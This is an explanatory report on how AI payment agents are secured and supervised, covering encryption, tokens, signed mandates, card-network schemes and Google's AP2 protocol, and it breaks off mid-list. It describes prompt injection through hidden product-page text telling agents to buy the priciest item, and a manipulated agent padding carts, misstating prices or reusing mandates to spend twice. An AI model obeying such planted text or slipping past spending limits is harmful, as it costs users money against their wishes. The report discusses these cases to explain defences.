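# Security, encryption and human supervision of AI payment agents under financial regulation

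## What a payment agent does and which rules apply to it

A payment agent is an AI system that can start or complete a payment on someone's behalf. A shopper might tell one to find a suitcase for less than $250 and buy it. A company might use one to check invoices against deliveries and pay those that match. Most payment agents combine a large language model, a program that generates text by picking likely next words, with tools it can use, such as a web browser and a digital wallet.

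*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), traces the use of AI in payments back to the 1980s, when American Express automated part of its credit authorisation with if-then rules. Later systems scored transactions for fraud. Throughout, a person or a firm still ordered each payment, and legislators wrote the rules on the assumption that somebody sees the price, proves who they are and can later say whether they agreed. An AI agent, however, may buy something based on a general instruction given weeks earlier.

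Companies that offer payment agents mostly keep a person in charge of them. A payment can go wrong because it goes to the wrong payee, is for the wrong goods or amount, or was prompted by an attacker. Whether supervision prevents these errors depends on what the person sees, how often they have to check, and whether they can still stop the payment.

### Use in late 2026

Meta's agent Muse browses the web, sends email, books travel and shops. In October 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent since 8 September, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and in the first week Meta had to ask Stripe, the payment company behind Muse's checkout,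 to raise credit limits. The 10 million includes anyone who set up an agent but never bought through it, so the number of buyers may be lower.

Card networks describe a much smaller business. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in the same month that agent commerce "remains very small in the big scheme" of the company's activity (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. If each of Muse's 10 million users had made ten purchases on Visa cards, those purchases would still be less than 0.04 per cent of that total. In July, before Muse's release, Mastercard cited research that put agents at 0.4 per cent of the world's online purchases by number and 0.2 per cent by value, so the average agent purchase would be worth half as much as the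 average online purchase. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to grow commercially.

In Europe, agent payments are still closer to a trial. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had bought from independent merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com, with cards from more than 30 European issuers. (An issuer is the bank or firm that gave the customer the card and decides whether to accept a charge.) The announcement named the banks but gave no transaction count. The medianet article *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) reports that by 20 November more than 40 European banks had joined the test programme and Visa was opening it to merchants and payment firms, starting with more than 85 companies. A year earlier, Visa had counted "hundreds" of controlled agent transactions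 and predicted that millions of consumers would buy through agents by the 2026 holiday season. Given Muse's numbers, that forecast looks reasonable for the United States but less so for Europe.

### One purchase, from request to settlement

Muse also serves to show who takes part in a purchase. Suppose a user in the United States wants that suitcase.

1. The user types the request in the Muse app or in WhatsApp.
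2. The agent provider, here Meta, runs the software that does the searching. Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, sets out Meta's account of the design. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a self-contained computer that exists as software in a data centre. Secure storage holds the user's passwords and payment details, and the agent can use them without seeing them.
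3. Having picked a suitcase, the agent has to get past Sentinel, a separate program that controls its access to the internet. Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Purchases need the user's approval.
4. A wallet supplies the means of payment. Muse uses Link, which belongs to Stripe. At more than 1 million businesses that accept Link, the agent pays with the method the user has saved there. For other shops, Stripe explains, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase.
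5. The merchant passes the card details and the amount to its processor, the firm that handles card payments for it. The processor sends a request through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer. The issuer checks the available funds and the risk of fraud, and accepts or refuses, normally within seconds.
6. Settlement follows, often a day or more later: the issuer pays the merchant's bank through the network and collects the money from the user.

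A single-use card adds a step between the merchant and the customer's bank. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how the merchant deals with a virtual card backed by the cards and bank accounts in the user's wallet. The bank that knows the customer best may therefore see a charge from a wallet but little about what was bought.

Davidovic and Tourpe divide the same process into three layers: forming the intent, authorising the payment and settling it. They would let the language model work on the intent and leave authorisation and settlement to fixed rules. A language model samples its output from probabilities, so it can choose a different suitcase when given the same request again, whereas a payment system has to treat the same instruction the same way every time. They see the danger as letting adaptive software make irreversible payments without proper controls. Under their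 scheme, a payment that breaks a rule either fails or goes back to the agent for revision.

The scheme is sensible, but it catches only one class of error. Fixed rules can confirm that $210 is below the user's limit and that the merchant exists, but they cannot detect that the agent chose a trunk when the user wanted a cabin bag.

### Encryption, hashes, signatures and tokens

Four techniques provide most of the protection in these systems, and a simplified version of the suitcase order shows how they differ. The agent orders from merchant number 12, for $210, on a card ending in 9010. These numbers are small enough to check by hand, but real systems use far longer ones.

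Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. For example, to send the number 9010 with the secret key 3718, the sender adds the two digit by digit, dropping any carried ten, and gets 2728. An eavesdropper sees only 2728, while the receiver subtracts the key and recovers 9010. Once the number is decrypted, it is no longer protected, so a merchant's server that stores it in readable form can still leak it. Meta plans a version of Muse that will encrypt the user's whole virtual machine under a key that only the user holds, which would keep Meta from reading the user's conversations. Encryption doesn't prevent an agent from placing a wrong order, however, such as one for an unsuitable suitcase.

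A hash is a short value that a fixed calculation produces from a message, so that a changed message almost certainly gives a different value. The toy hash adds the merchant number to the amount and takes the remainder after dividing by 31. The order gives 12 + 210 = 222, remainder 5. If someone raises the amount to $310, the remainder becomes 12, which reveals the change. The toy hash is weak because $241 also gives 5, whereas cryptographers design real hash functions to make such a match infeasible to find. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can alter the order can also replace its hash, unless the original hash is stored where the attacker can't change it.

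A digital signature adds the missing secret. It is a value made with a secret key that shows which key approved a message and that the message has not changed. In a miniature of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the user's phone holds the secret number 7, and everyone knows the public numbers 3 and 33. The calculation runs as follows:

- To sign, the phone raises the hash to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 5⁷ = 78,125, the signature is 14.
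- To check, the merchant raises the signature to the 3rd power and again takes the remainder. Since 14³ = 2,744, the result is 5, which matches the hash of the order.
- For the altered $310 order the hash is 12, and the check fails.

Anyone could work out the 7 from numbers this small, so real keys run to hundreds of digits. Even a perfect signature does not prove that the phone's owner was holding it, or that the person holding it read the order before approving. The same limits apply to a mandate, which is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

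Tokenisation replaces a card number with a substitute that works only under set conditions. To replace card number 9010, for example, a token service picks 5563 at random, stores it next to 9010, and limits the token to one purchase of at most $210 at merchant 12. Nobody can calculate 9010 from 5563, and a thief who copies the token cannot spend it at another shop. Link's single-use card works on this principle. The agent can still use the token to buy the wrong suitcase at merchant 12.

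None of the four techniques stops prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a product page might contain text that human shoppers can't see, instructing agents to choose the most expensive suitcase. The page can still arrive over an encrypted connection, and the resulting order can still have a valid signature and token.

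### Four forms of human oversight

That leaves the judgement to a person, and people supervise agents in four ways that differ mainly in when the person looks.

Under per-action approval, a person accepts or refuses each action before it happens. Muse works this way for purchases and for sending email, and Link lets users review each spending request on the web or in an app. A person who checks carefully can catch mistakes, such as a trunk chosen instead of a cabin bag. But people who see many requests tend to start accepting them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue, and an agent that asks more often makes this more likely. Approval also causes delay. Davidovic and Tourpe note that when a firm optimises its payment flows as a whole, a payment that waits for human approval can increase liquidity risk, the risk of lacking ready money when other payments fall due. They would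 require approval only for high-risk or high-value transactions.

A standing rule is an instruction given in advance that allows a whole class of actions, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask the user first. Examples are "never spend more than $250" and "ask me before buying from a new shop". The user decides once, and the software applies the rule every time. Muse users can let the agent read their email but not send any, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, adds that permissions are time-limited. However, a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and its author may not be the user. Muse proceeds with low-risk tasks and stops at consequential ones, and Meta decided which tasks are which when it designed the product.

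Live monitoring means that a person watches the agent's activity as it happens and can stop it. For banks, Davidovic and Tourpe suggest dashboards of agent decisions, manual overrides and "kill switches" like those that automated trading operators already use. They warn that a badly designed switch can become a single point of failure and that an attacker who triggers it can shut down a payment service, so they prefer graduated responses that contain a fault locally. Speed is a harder problem, because an agent may finish many payments before anyone reacts. They acknowledge that human checks "are not sufficient on their own", particularly when failures come fast or in clusters.

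Reviewing payments afterwards relies on records, and it can stop a wrong payment from being repeated but can't prevent the first one. Muse shows its user a full trail of what the agent has done and what it plans to do next. A user who spots the trunk there can send it back or dispute the charge. Reversing a payment may be difficult or impossible once it has reached legal finality, the point after which the law treats it as complete.

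### Five demands on a payment

The rules for payment agents come mainly from payment law, data protection law and anti-money-laundering law, and their details vary by country. Most of what a payment service provider (a bank or other regulated firm that executes payments or holds payment accounts) must do under these laws can be summarized as five requirements, and the industry has a usual way of meeting each.

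| Demand | What it means for the suitcase | Safeguard usually offered |
|---|---|---|
| Valid consent | The user agreed to this purchase, or to a class of purchases that includes it | Per-action approval or a signed mandate |
| Authentication | The person who agreed is the account holder | A passkey or another proof of identity |
| Data protection | Card number and personal details reach only those who need them | Encryption and tokenisation |
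| Records | Someone can later establish who ordered what, and when | Audit trails, with hashes and signatures against tampering |
| A party who answers for losses | The user knows who must refund a wrong payment | Refund and dispute rules, sometimes with insurance |

Consent rules fit payment agents least well. Davidovic and Tourpe write that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. A user who approves the suitcase on screen has given that instruction, but one who told the agent last month to "replace my luggage when there is a sale" has given something vaguer, and no instruction matches the particular payment. Davidovic and Tourpe call this the "instruction gap".

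Firms also designed their authentication for human customers, including both know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the legally required verification of a customer's identity by a financial firm, and logins that ask for several proofs. With an agent, a firm has two questions to answer instead of one: whose agent it is, and whether that person wanted this payment. Visa's European transactions authenticate the person with passkeys, which are login secrets stored on a device and unlocked by its owner, typically with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Visa says passkeys support strong customer authentication, the European requirement that payers prove their identity with at least two independent factors.

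Keeping records is in tension with data protection, because an audit trail good enough to settle a dispute also shows what the user asked for, considered and bought, and somebody has to store it safely.

The IMF note finds the law on losses unclear. Existing rules assume human intent, which makes it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from the user's own negligence when an agent invents a false detail and sends money to the wrong place. Commercial protection covers some losses. Muse purchases through Link come with purchase protection, which Rijo lists under four headings: damage, loss and theft; no-fee returns; price drops; and a refund guarantee. The help page states the ceilings in pounds, from £250 to £1,000 per claim, although Muse launched only in the United States. No-fee returns might help the buyer of the trunk, but none of the four headings is for payments that the user never authorised.

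## How card networks keep card numbers from agents and record consent

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay let an agent pay by card without holding the customer's card number. Both schemes replace the number with a token reserved for one agent, limit what the token can buy, and keep a record of what the customer asked for. The tokens build on those already used for phone payments. The record of consent is newer and depends more on what the agent reports.

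### From enrolling a card to paying with it

An agent provider first has to register. Visa requires it to join a registry of agents, so that Visa can check the agent's signature later, and to work through two test environments before it handles live payments. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), written for businesses that build an agent into their own website, sets out the steps that follow. Applied to the suitcase, and with the checks that Visa describes elsewhere, they are these:

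1. The customer enters the card details on the provider's site. The agent sends Visa an enrolment request, and Visa creates a token but marks it as pending.
2. The customer proves that the card is theirs. The issuer may accept the customer's device at once, or it may ask for more, such as a one-time code by text message, a confirmation in the bank's app or a phone call. The customer then creates a passkey on the device, which spares them repeated checks with the issuer. The token becomes active, and only this agent can use it.
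3. The customer asks for a suitcase under $250 and confirms the request with the passkey. The agent sends Visa a record that must contain a description, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Visa replies with an instruction number.
4. The agent shows some suitcases. The customer picks one, and then picks a card.
5. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials, quoting the instruction number, the merchant and the total. Visa checks the agent's signature and compares the request with the instruction. If they match, the agent gets the token together with a cryptogram, a one-time code computed for this payment.
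6. The agent enters these credentials in the merchant's checkout. When the charge reaches Visa, Visa compares it with the agent's request in step 5. The issuer then checks funds and fraud risk, as it does for other card payments.
7. The agent reports the completed purchase to Visa, which can use the report to track the order and handle a dispute.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters for supervision. The customer uses the passkey before seeing any suitcases, so the passkey confirms a request with a price ceiling. The customer chooses the product afterwards, but Visa learns of that choice only through the agent. Visa's product page describes the reverse order, in which a cardholder selects a pair of shoes and the agent then asks for her passkey. That order gives better evidence of consent because the cardholder confirms a product she has seen.

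The instruction can also contain little detail, because the preferred merchant, the quantity and the customer's own words are optional, as are the product names in step 5. One of Visa's sample requests is for a morning flight from Austin to Chicago on 14 September, with a limit of $350. Software can easily check the price against that limit, but a $340 evening flight would also pass. The error would go unnoticed unless the agent sent the departure time and somebody checked it.

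Parts of the system were unfinished when Visa last revised the guide, in December 2025. The guide describes the passkey service as a pilot that might contain bugs. Visa's product page also lists supporting services that the scheme needs, including one that links the merchant named by the agent with the merchant named in the charge. Without that link, step 6 can confirm the amount but cannot reliably confirm the merchant.

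Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay in April 2025 on similar principles. It registers and verifies each agent before letting it pay with what it calls agentic tokens, and it promises that issuers and merchants will be able to recognise an agent's transactions. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, by Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez (2025), lists the data that can accompany a purchase: the contents of the cart, the spending limit, how long the permission is valid, and whether the customer took part or left the purchase to the agent. A merchant that receives the cart contents has a better chance of settling a dispute over which item was ordered. But merchants get these data only if they build a closer connection to the agents. For other merchants, Mastercard offers a token that fits the ordinary card fields of a checkout page.

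### How a shop recognises an agent

An online shop also needs to distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Shops have usually relied on the visitor's network address and software name, which are both easy to fake. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a registered agent instead signs its requests to the shop. This protocol and Agent Pay are both based on a method called Web Bot Auth.

Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for many shops, checks agents' signatures for them. Cloudflare looks up the agent's public key in a directory run by Visa or Mastercard. It confirms that the signature has not expired, which in their example means it is less than an hour old. It then checks the nonce, a value that the agent may use only once, because a repeated nonce suggests that somebody has copied an earlier request. A tag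 shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Finally, Cloudflare verifies the signature itself. A shop can have Cloudflare do all these checks without changing its own systems.

These checks identify the agent but do not catch prompt injection, since a misled agent signs its requests with the same key.

### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a card's number, expiry date and security code can try them at any online shop. Some issuers ask for further proof. If the issuer doesn't, the thief can keep buying until a fraud check or the cardholder blocks the card. The cardholder then has to replace the old number everywhere it was saved.

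An agent token is far less useful to a thief than a card number. Only one agent can use it, and each payment needs a new cryptogram. A thief who intercepts the token together with an unused cryptogram might complete one payment, for the amount and merchant the agent had already named. The thief would have up to a week to do so under Visa's sample request, which specifies a lifetime of 10,080 minutes. In Basis Theory's *Agentic Payments Implementation*, a manual from a company that stores card data for other businesses, a cryptogram expires within half an hour.

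A thief would gain more by attacking the system that requests the credentials. Basis Theory's clients first create an allowance, its term for a mandate, such as $100 for office supplies at one shop. Once the allowance is active, the client's server can draw single-use credentials from it, perhaps $25 at a time, without asking the customer again. Someone who stole the server's key after the first $25 could spend the remaining $75, but only at that shop.

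A thief can use the same key to create new allowances. With Visa's tokens this gains the thief little, because the customer must approve each new allowance before it works. But in Basis Theory's example the same card is also available through Stripe, where a new allowance takes effect immediately, without the customer's approval. A person approves the spending there only if the agent's developer has added an approval step. The customer's control over the same card can therefore vary greatly with the route the agent uses, and the card statement may not show which route that was.

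Basis Theory's design also guards against ordinary mistakes. It deducts from the allowance when it issues a credential, whether or not the purchase succeeds, so repeated failed checkouts can use up the allowance but not exceed it. Developers attach a unique key to each checkout attempt, which prevents a repeated request from producing a second payment. Deleting the stored card cancels every allowance that draws on it. A user who notices a problem can use this almost as a kill switch, though it doesn't reverse payments that have already gone through.

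### The card industry's security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card numbers, and to systems that could affect their security. Card networks and banks impose it mainly through contracts. A business that stores card numbers must make them unreadable, for example by encrypting them. It must also encrypt card numbers that it sends over public networks, restrict access to staff who need it, log that access and test its defences regularly. After a payment has been through authorisation, a merchant may not keep the card's security code, even encrypted.

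Tokenisation takes an agent out of the scope of PCI DSS only if the card number never reaches the agent or the systems around it. Basis Theory provides a payment form that sends the number straight to its own vault, so the developer's servers handle only a token. It also accepts numbers sent from a developer's servers, but recommends this only to firms whose systems are already in scope. Visa's guide begins with a request that contains the full card number, and the firm that sends it has to comply with PCI DSS even if its agent handles only tokens afterwards. The vault that connects tokens to card numbers is always in scope.

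Card numbers are harder to keep from agents that fill in web forms. A user may paste a card number into the chat, and it can then be stored in the conversation history, the provider's logs and the screenshots the agent takes of a checkout page. If the security code is stored there too, the provider may be breaking the standard without knowing it.

Single-use card numbers may fall within the scope of the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains it, warned in its 2011 guidance on tokenisation that a token may remain in scope if it can itself start a payment. A single-use number with its own security code can do this, while a network token normally can't without its cryptogram. A provider would therefore be wise to confirm with its assessor whether single-use numbers are in scope before giving them to an agent.

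### EMVCo's proposal for sharing the instruction

PCI DSS does not cover whether a purchase is what the customer wanted, and the issuer cannot easily judge this because it sees the charge but not the customer's instruction. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the first three baskets in a month cost $70, $90 and $80, a fourth at $75 brings the total to $315. The agent has then broken its instructions, even though the token is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. If the agent split the baskets between a Visa card and a Mastercard, neither network would see the total.

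EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards and card tokens, published a draft framework on 1 September that would address this. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer in which the parties to a payment can register, reference, retrieve and manage what a consumer has authorised. For the groceries, the four functions might work like this:

- **Register:** the agent's provider enters the $300 monthly limit after the customer has agreed to it.
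- **Reference:** each payment carries a pointer to that entry.
- **Retrieve:** the issuer, if it has permission, looks up the entry before it accepts the charge, or later if the customer disputes it.
- **Manage:** the service keeps the entry current as the agent spends money, or as the customer changes or withdraws the permission.

Mastercard has a signed record of consent, called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work with Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The record links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It uses selective disclosure. In the usual form of this technique, the signature covers a separate hash for each detail, and the holder reveals only the details each party needs. An issuer could then verify the price of a basket without learning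 what was in it.

But a signed record doesn't change after signing, so a $300 limit still reads $300 after part of the budget has been spent. EMVCo therefore presents Intent Services as a complement to signed records, for cases such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. The service would add to the tension between keeping records and protecting data, because several companies might have access to a household's shopping history. It also wouldn't help much with vague instructions. An issuer can add up grocery bills but has no obvious way to judge whether a suitcase is a sensible replacement for the old one.

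EMVCo may later specify two other tools. "Know Your Agent" capabilities would identify the agent in a payment and pass on relevant facts about it. "Agentic Transaction Indicators" would mark a charge as one that an agent made for a consumer. Issuers need to tell agent purchases from others before they can apply separate fraud rules to them or count how many go wrong. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International have also begun working outside EMVCo to make their ways of identifying agents compatible, according to Digital Transactions (2026).

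The public comment period on Intent Services ended on 30 September 2026. The draft is a technical consultation and does not require any bank, merchant or network to take part. There may be some consumer demand for it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56 per cent of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let one authorise payments.

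### How strong the cryptography is

Visa's guide has businesses generate a 2,048-bit RSA key for encrypting messages that contain card data and replace it after three years. As Cloudflare describes it, the agents sign with Ed25519, a newer method whose 256-bit keys are about as hard to break as 3,000-bit RSA keys.

Breaking an RSA key means finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. In the miniature example above, that product was 33, which is easy to factor into 3 × 11. In September 2026, the website PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, had been factored with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, 16 days after the factoring of the 862-bit RSA-260.

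From there to 2,048 bits is still a long way. With the number field sieve, the method behind earlier records, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The exponent is about 56.7 for 896 bits and 81.0 for 2,048 bits. The difference is 24.3, so the longer key takes about e^24.3, or 35 billion, times as much work. The formula is approximate, and a better algorithm would reduce the margin.

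When a checkout accepts only ordinary card fields, the agent receives a single-use card number with a changing security code. In Basis Theory's example the code has three digits, so a thief who knew everything else would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. The protection comes mostly from limits on which merchant can charge the card and how much.

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and Ed25519. The US standards agency NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. That November, it proposed a draft timetable that would discourage the use of 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow RSA and Ed25519 entirely after 2035. NIST writes its standards for government systems, but they also influence banking. PCI DSS already requires firms to keep a list of the cryptography they use, review it every year and plan to replace methods that become weak.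 Cryptograms recorded today pose little risk because they will expire long before such a computer exists. Purchase instructions stay sensitive for much longer, and an attacker can store encrypted copies now to decrypt later, so firms have good reason to replace the encryption on those first.

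## How Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns consent into a signed record

Visa learns which product a customer chose only from the agent's report. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies less on the agent. The shop signs the cart, the user's approval is also signed, and each company handling the payment checks the signatures before acting.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. At the same time, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to write its own specifications for agent purchases.

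AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection in today's agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every language model and agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. AP2 gives the other parties a way to refuse a purchase that the user has not authorised, rather than trying to make the agent trustworthy.

### Five roles, one of them without AI

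The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

- **Shopping Agent:** finds products, assembles the cart and completes the purchase.
- **Merchant:** signs the cart and checks that the agent is allowed to buy it.
- **Credential Provider:** holds the user's means of payment, as a digital wallet does, and releases a payment token after checking the agent's authority.
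- **Merchant Payment Processor:** processes the payment and checks that the token belongs to this cart.
- **Trusted Surface:** shows the user what the agent wants to do and obtains the user's approval.

The Trusted Surface must not use a language model. It could be a wallet, the issuer's app, a web browser or a fixed part of the shopping app. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may communicate through a language model, but ordinary code must do their checks. One company may take on several or all of the five roles, but then fewer outsiders check the purchase.

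One sample approval screen in the documentation lists a single Holland Lop rabbit at $150. The agent supplies the text for this screen and, separately, the mandates to be signed. The Trusted Surface therefore has to make sure the two match, or the user could see the rabbit on screen and approve a different purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists faithful display among the security requirements a deployment has to meet. It assumes only that the Trusted Surface doesn't run on a language model.

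### Mandates, receipts and keys

AP2 splits the user's permission into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, card network and processor what the agent may pay. Agents and shops exchange carts using a protocol called UCP. Its *AP2 Mandates* (2026) says the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects funds.

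Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits but doesn't specify a purchase. A closed mandate authorises either one particular cart or the payment for it, and the agent needs both of these closed mandates for every purchase.

The merchant then signs a Checkout Receipt, and the processor signs a Payment Receipt. Each receipt contains the outcome, an error code if the purchase failed, and the hash of the corresponding closed mandate.

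AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign a user's approval. Under the "User Credential" model, an outside issuer gives the user's wallet a credential, and the wallet signs with the matching key. Under the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, the company behind the agent signs with its own key once the user has approved in its app. The second model is easier to set up because the user needs no credential in advance, but its evidence is weaker if the user tells the provider they never approved a purchase, because the provider signed the record itself. The provider also has to keep the key away from the agent, which could otherwise approve its own purchases.

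### Buying with the user present

Suppose a user wants running shoes and stays in the app until the agent has bought them.

1. The agent finds a pair for 115 euros, including delivery, and fills a cart.
2. The merchant writes a checkout, which lists the items, the price and the terms, and signs it.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the user has, and picks one.
4. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of the signed checkout.
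5. The Trusted Surface shows the user the details and confirms the user's identity, for example by fingerprint. It then signs both mandates.
6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
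8. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue their receipts.

When the user is present, they approve each action, and AP2 produces a signed record of that approval. The card issuer can still demand further proof of identity, as it can for other online card payments. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page could often replace this flow, because the user approves the final cart either way. AP2 is therefore most useful when the user is absent.

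### Buying with the user absent

In this mode the user approves limits before there is a cart. The agent first tells the user what it understands the task to be, then drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. The Trusted Surface shows them to the user, confirms the user's identity and signs them, after which the user can leave. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key.

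Later, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout as before. This time the agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the merchant. Each recipient checks that the purchase stays within the user's limits.

| Record | Signer when the user is present | Signer when the user is absent |
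|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Trusted Surface, after the user approves the limits |
| Closed mandates | Trusted Surface, after the user approves the cart | Agent |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment Receipt | Processor | Processor |

The user therefore approves a set of limits rather than a specific pair of shoes. An open mandate is a standing rule that other companies can verify and enforce. Whether European payment law accepts consent given this early is a separate question. Reading the limits once should cause less approval fatigue than approving each purchase, but the user can't spot a problem that appears only in the cart. In the documentation's sample purchase, the checkout includes shipping and return terms, but none of the published limits covers them, so a pair of shoes that the user can't return would pass every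 check.

In that sample, the open mandates are valid for an hour, and the agent signs the closed ones 13 and 19 seconds after the open ones. Live monitoring would hardly help at that speed. However, a merchant or credential provider that can't tell whether a purchase fits the limits may return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart.

### Running shoes under 120 euros from two shops

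Suppose the user tells the agent to buy running shoes for under 120 euros from either of two shops, Alba and Brio, and then leaves. AP2 has no way to express "running shoes", because the limits it defines for the Checkout Mandate cover only merchants and product numbers. The agent must therefore search both shops first and propose particular shoes, perhaps two models in size 42 at each shop. If each shop uses its own numbering, the user is asked to approve four product numbers, each with a title.

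A longer list gives the agent more choice but is harder for the user to check. How precisely the list limits the purchase also depends on how shops number their products. In the documentation's sample, the shoe's product number includes its size. If Alba used one number for all sizes, a pair in size 38 could pass.

The open mandates would contain these limits:

| Limit | Mandate | How the mandate expresses it | Who checks it |
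|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of an approved model | Checkout | Four product numbers, quantity 1 | Merchant |
| Alba or Brio | Both | List of two shops | Merchant and credential provider |
| At most 120 euros | Payment | Currency EUR, maximum 12,000 | Credential provider |
| Only for this shopping task | Payment | Hash of the open Checkout Mandate | Processor |

The maximum is 12,000 because AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies a whole number of cents, although an example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50. A strict reading of "under 120 euros" would make the maximum 11,999. A credential provider that took 12,000 to mean euros would let the agent spend up to 100 times the intended limit.

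#### The hash that ties the records together

Say the agent finds a pair at Alba for 109 euros plus 6 euros for delivery. Alba signs a checkout for 115 euros, and the agent computes its hash. If Alba is merchant number 21, the toy hash used earlier adds 21 and 115 to get 136, then divides by 31, leaving a remainder of 12. Both closed mandates contain this number. A real hash covers the whole signed checkout, including the products. In the documentation's sample, both mandates contain the same 43-character value.

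Each of the three verifiers then does its own checks:

- **Alba** checks the signatures on the open and closed Checkout Mandates and that the closed one belongs to the open one. It recomputes the hash from its latest checkout and gets 12. It also confirms that it is on the list of shops and that the cart contains one approved pair and nothing else.
- **The credential provider** checks the signatures on the Payment Mandates, that 11,500 cents is within the limit, and that Alba is an approved payee. It then releases the token.
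- **The processor** checks that the token and the checkout have the same hash, and that the payment belongs to the shopping task the user approved.

A verifier that comes across a kind of limit it doesn't know must refuse the purchase.

The check on products covers the whole cart. If a manipulated agent added socks, the cart would contain two items but the mandate would allow only one, and Alba should refuse. For longer lists, the specification suggests a maximum-flow calculation, which finds the largest number of items that can be matched to the user's requirements. Suppose the user wants one pair of either model A or model B and another pair that must be model A, and the cart contains one pair of each. A simple program might assign model A to the flexible requirement and then wrongly reject the cart because model B can't meet the other requirement. The maximum-flow calculation assigns model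 B to the flexible requirement and accepts the cart.

#### Why a 130-euro cart should fail

If the cart costs 130 euros, the credential provider compares 13,000 cents with the limit of 12,000 and refuses to release a token. Alba would not have noticed the excess, because the shop and the shoes are both on the approved lists and the price limit is in the other mandate.

A manipulated agent might try to hide the price by writing 115 euros in the Payment Mandate. The credential provider can't see the cart, so it might release a token for that amount. Alba would then request 130 euros with a token that covers only 115, and the processor should refuse. If the agent instead reused the mandates from the 115-euro cart, the hashes would differ. The toy hash of the 130-euro cart is 27, since 21 + 130 = 151, which leaves 27 after division by 31.

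#### Why a reused mandate should fail

A thief who copies the closed Payment Mandate can't use it for another cart, because the mandate contains the hash of the original cart. It also names its intended recipient and includes a nonce, which helps the recipient recognise a copy.

The agent itself is harder to stop because it holds the secret key. It could sign a second pair of closed mandates under the same open ones and buy another pair of shoes for 115 euros. Each purchase would be within the limit, but the user would have paid 230 euros. AP2 forbids the agent to present the open mandates again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. AP2 also suggests that ordinary code, outside the language model, should control the agent's key and enforce this rule.

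Credential providers, networks and processors may also refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to, even though it treats the agent as a potential attacker. Aviv and colleagues set a stricter rule, under which verifiers must reject a closed mandate that has already been used and may accept an open one again only if its limits permit repeat purchases.

AP2 lets a user set how often the agent may buy, how many times, and a total budget. To enforce these limits, someone has to keep track of the agent's purchases. A credential provider could refuse the basket that exceeds the monthly grocery budget described earlier, but only if the previous payments had gone through it too.

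### How each party sees only part of the record

AP2 writes its mandates as SD-JWTs, a format for signed data that supports selective disclosure. For the list of shops, it works like this:

1. The software combines each shop's name with a salt, a long random value, and hashes the result.
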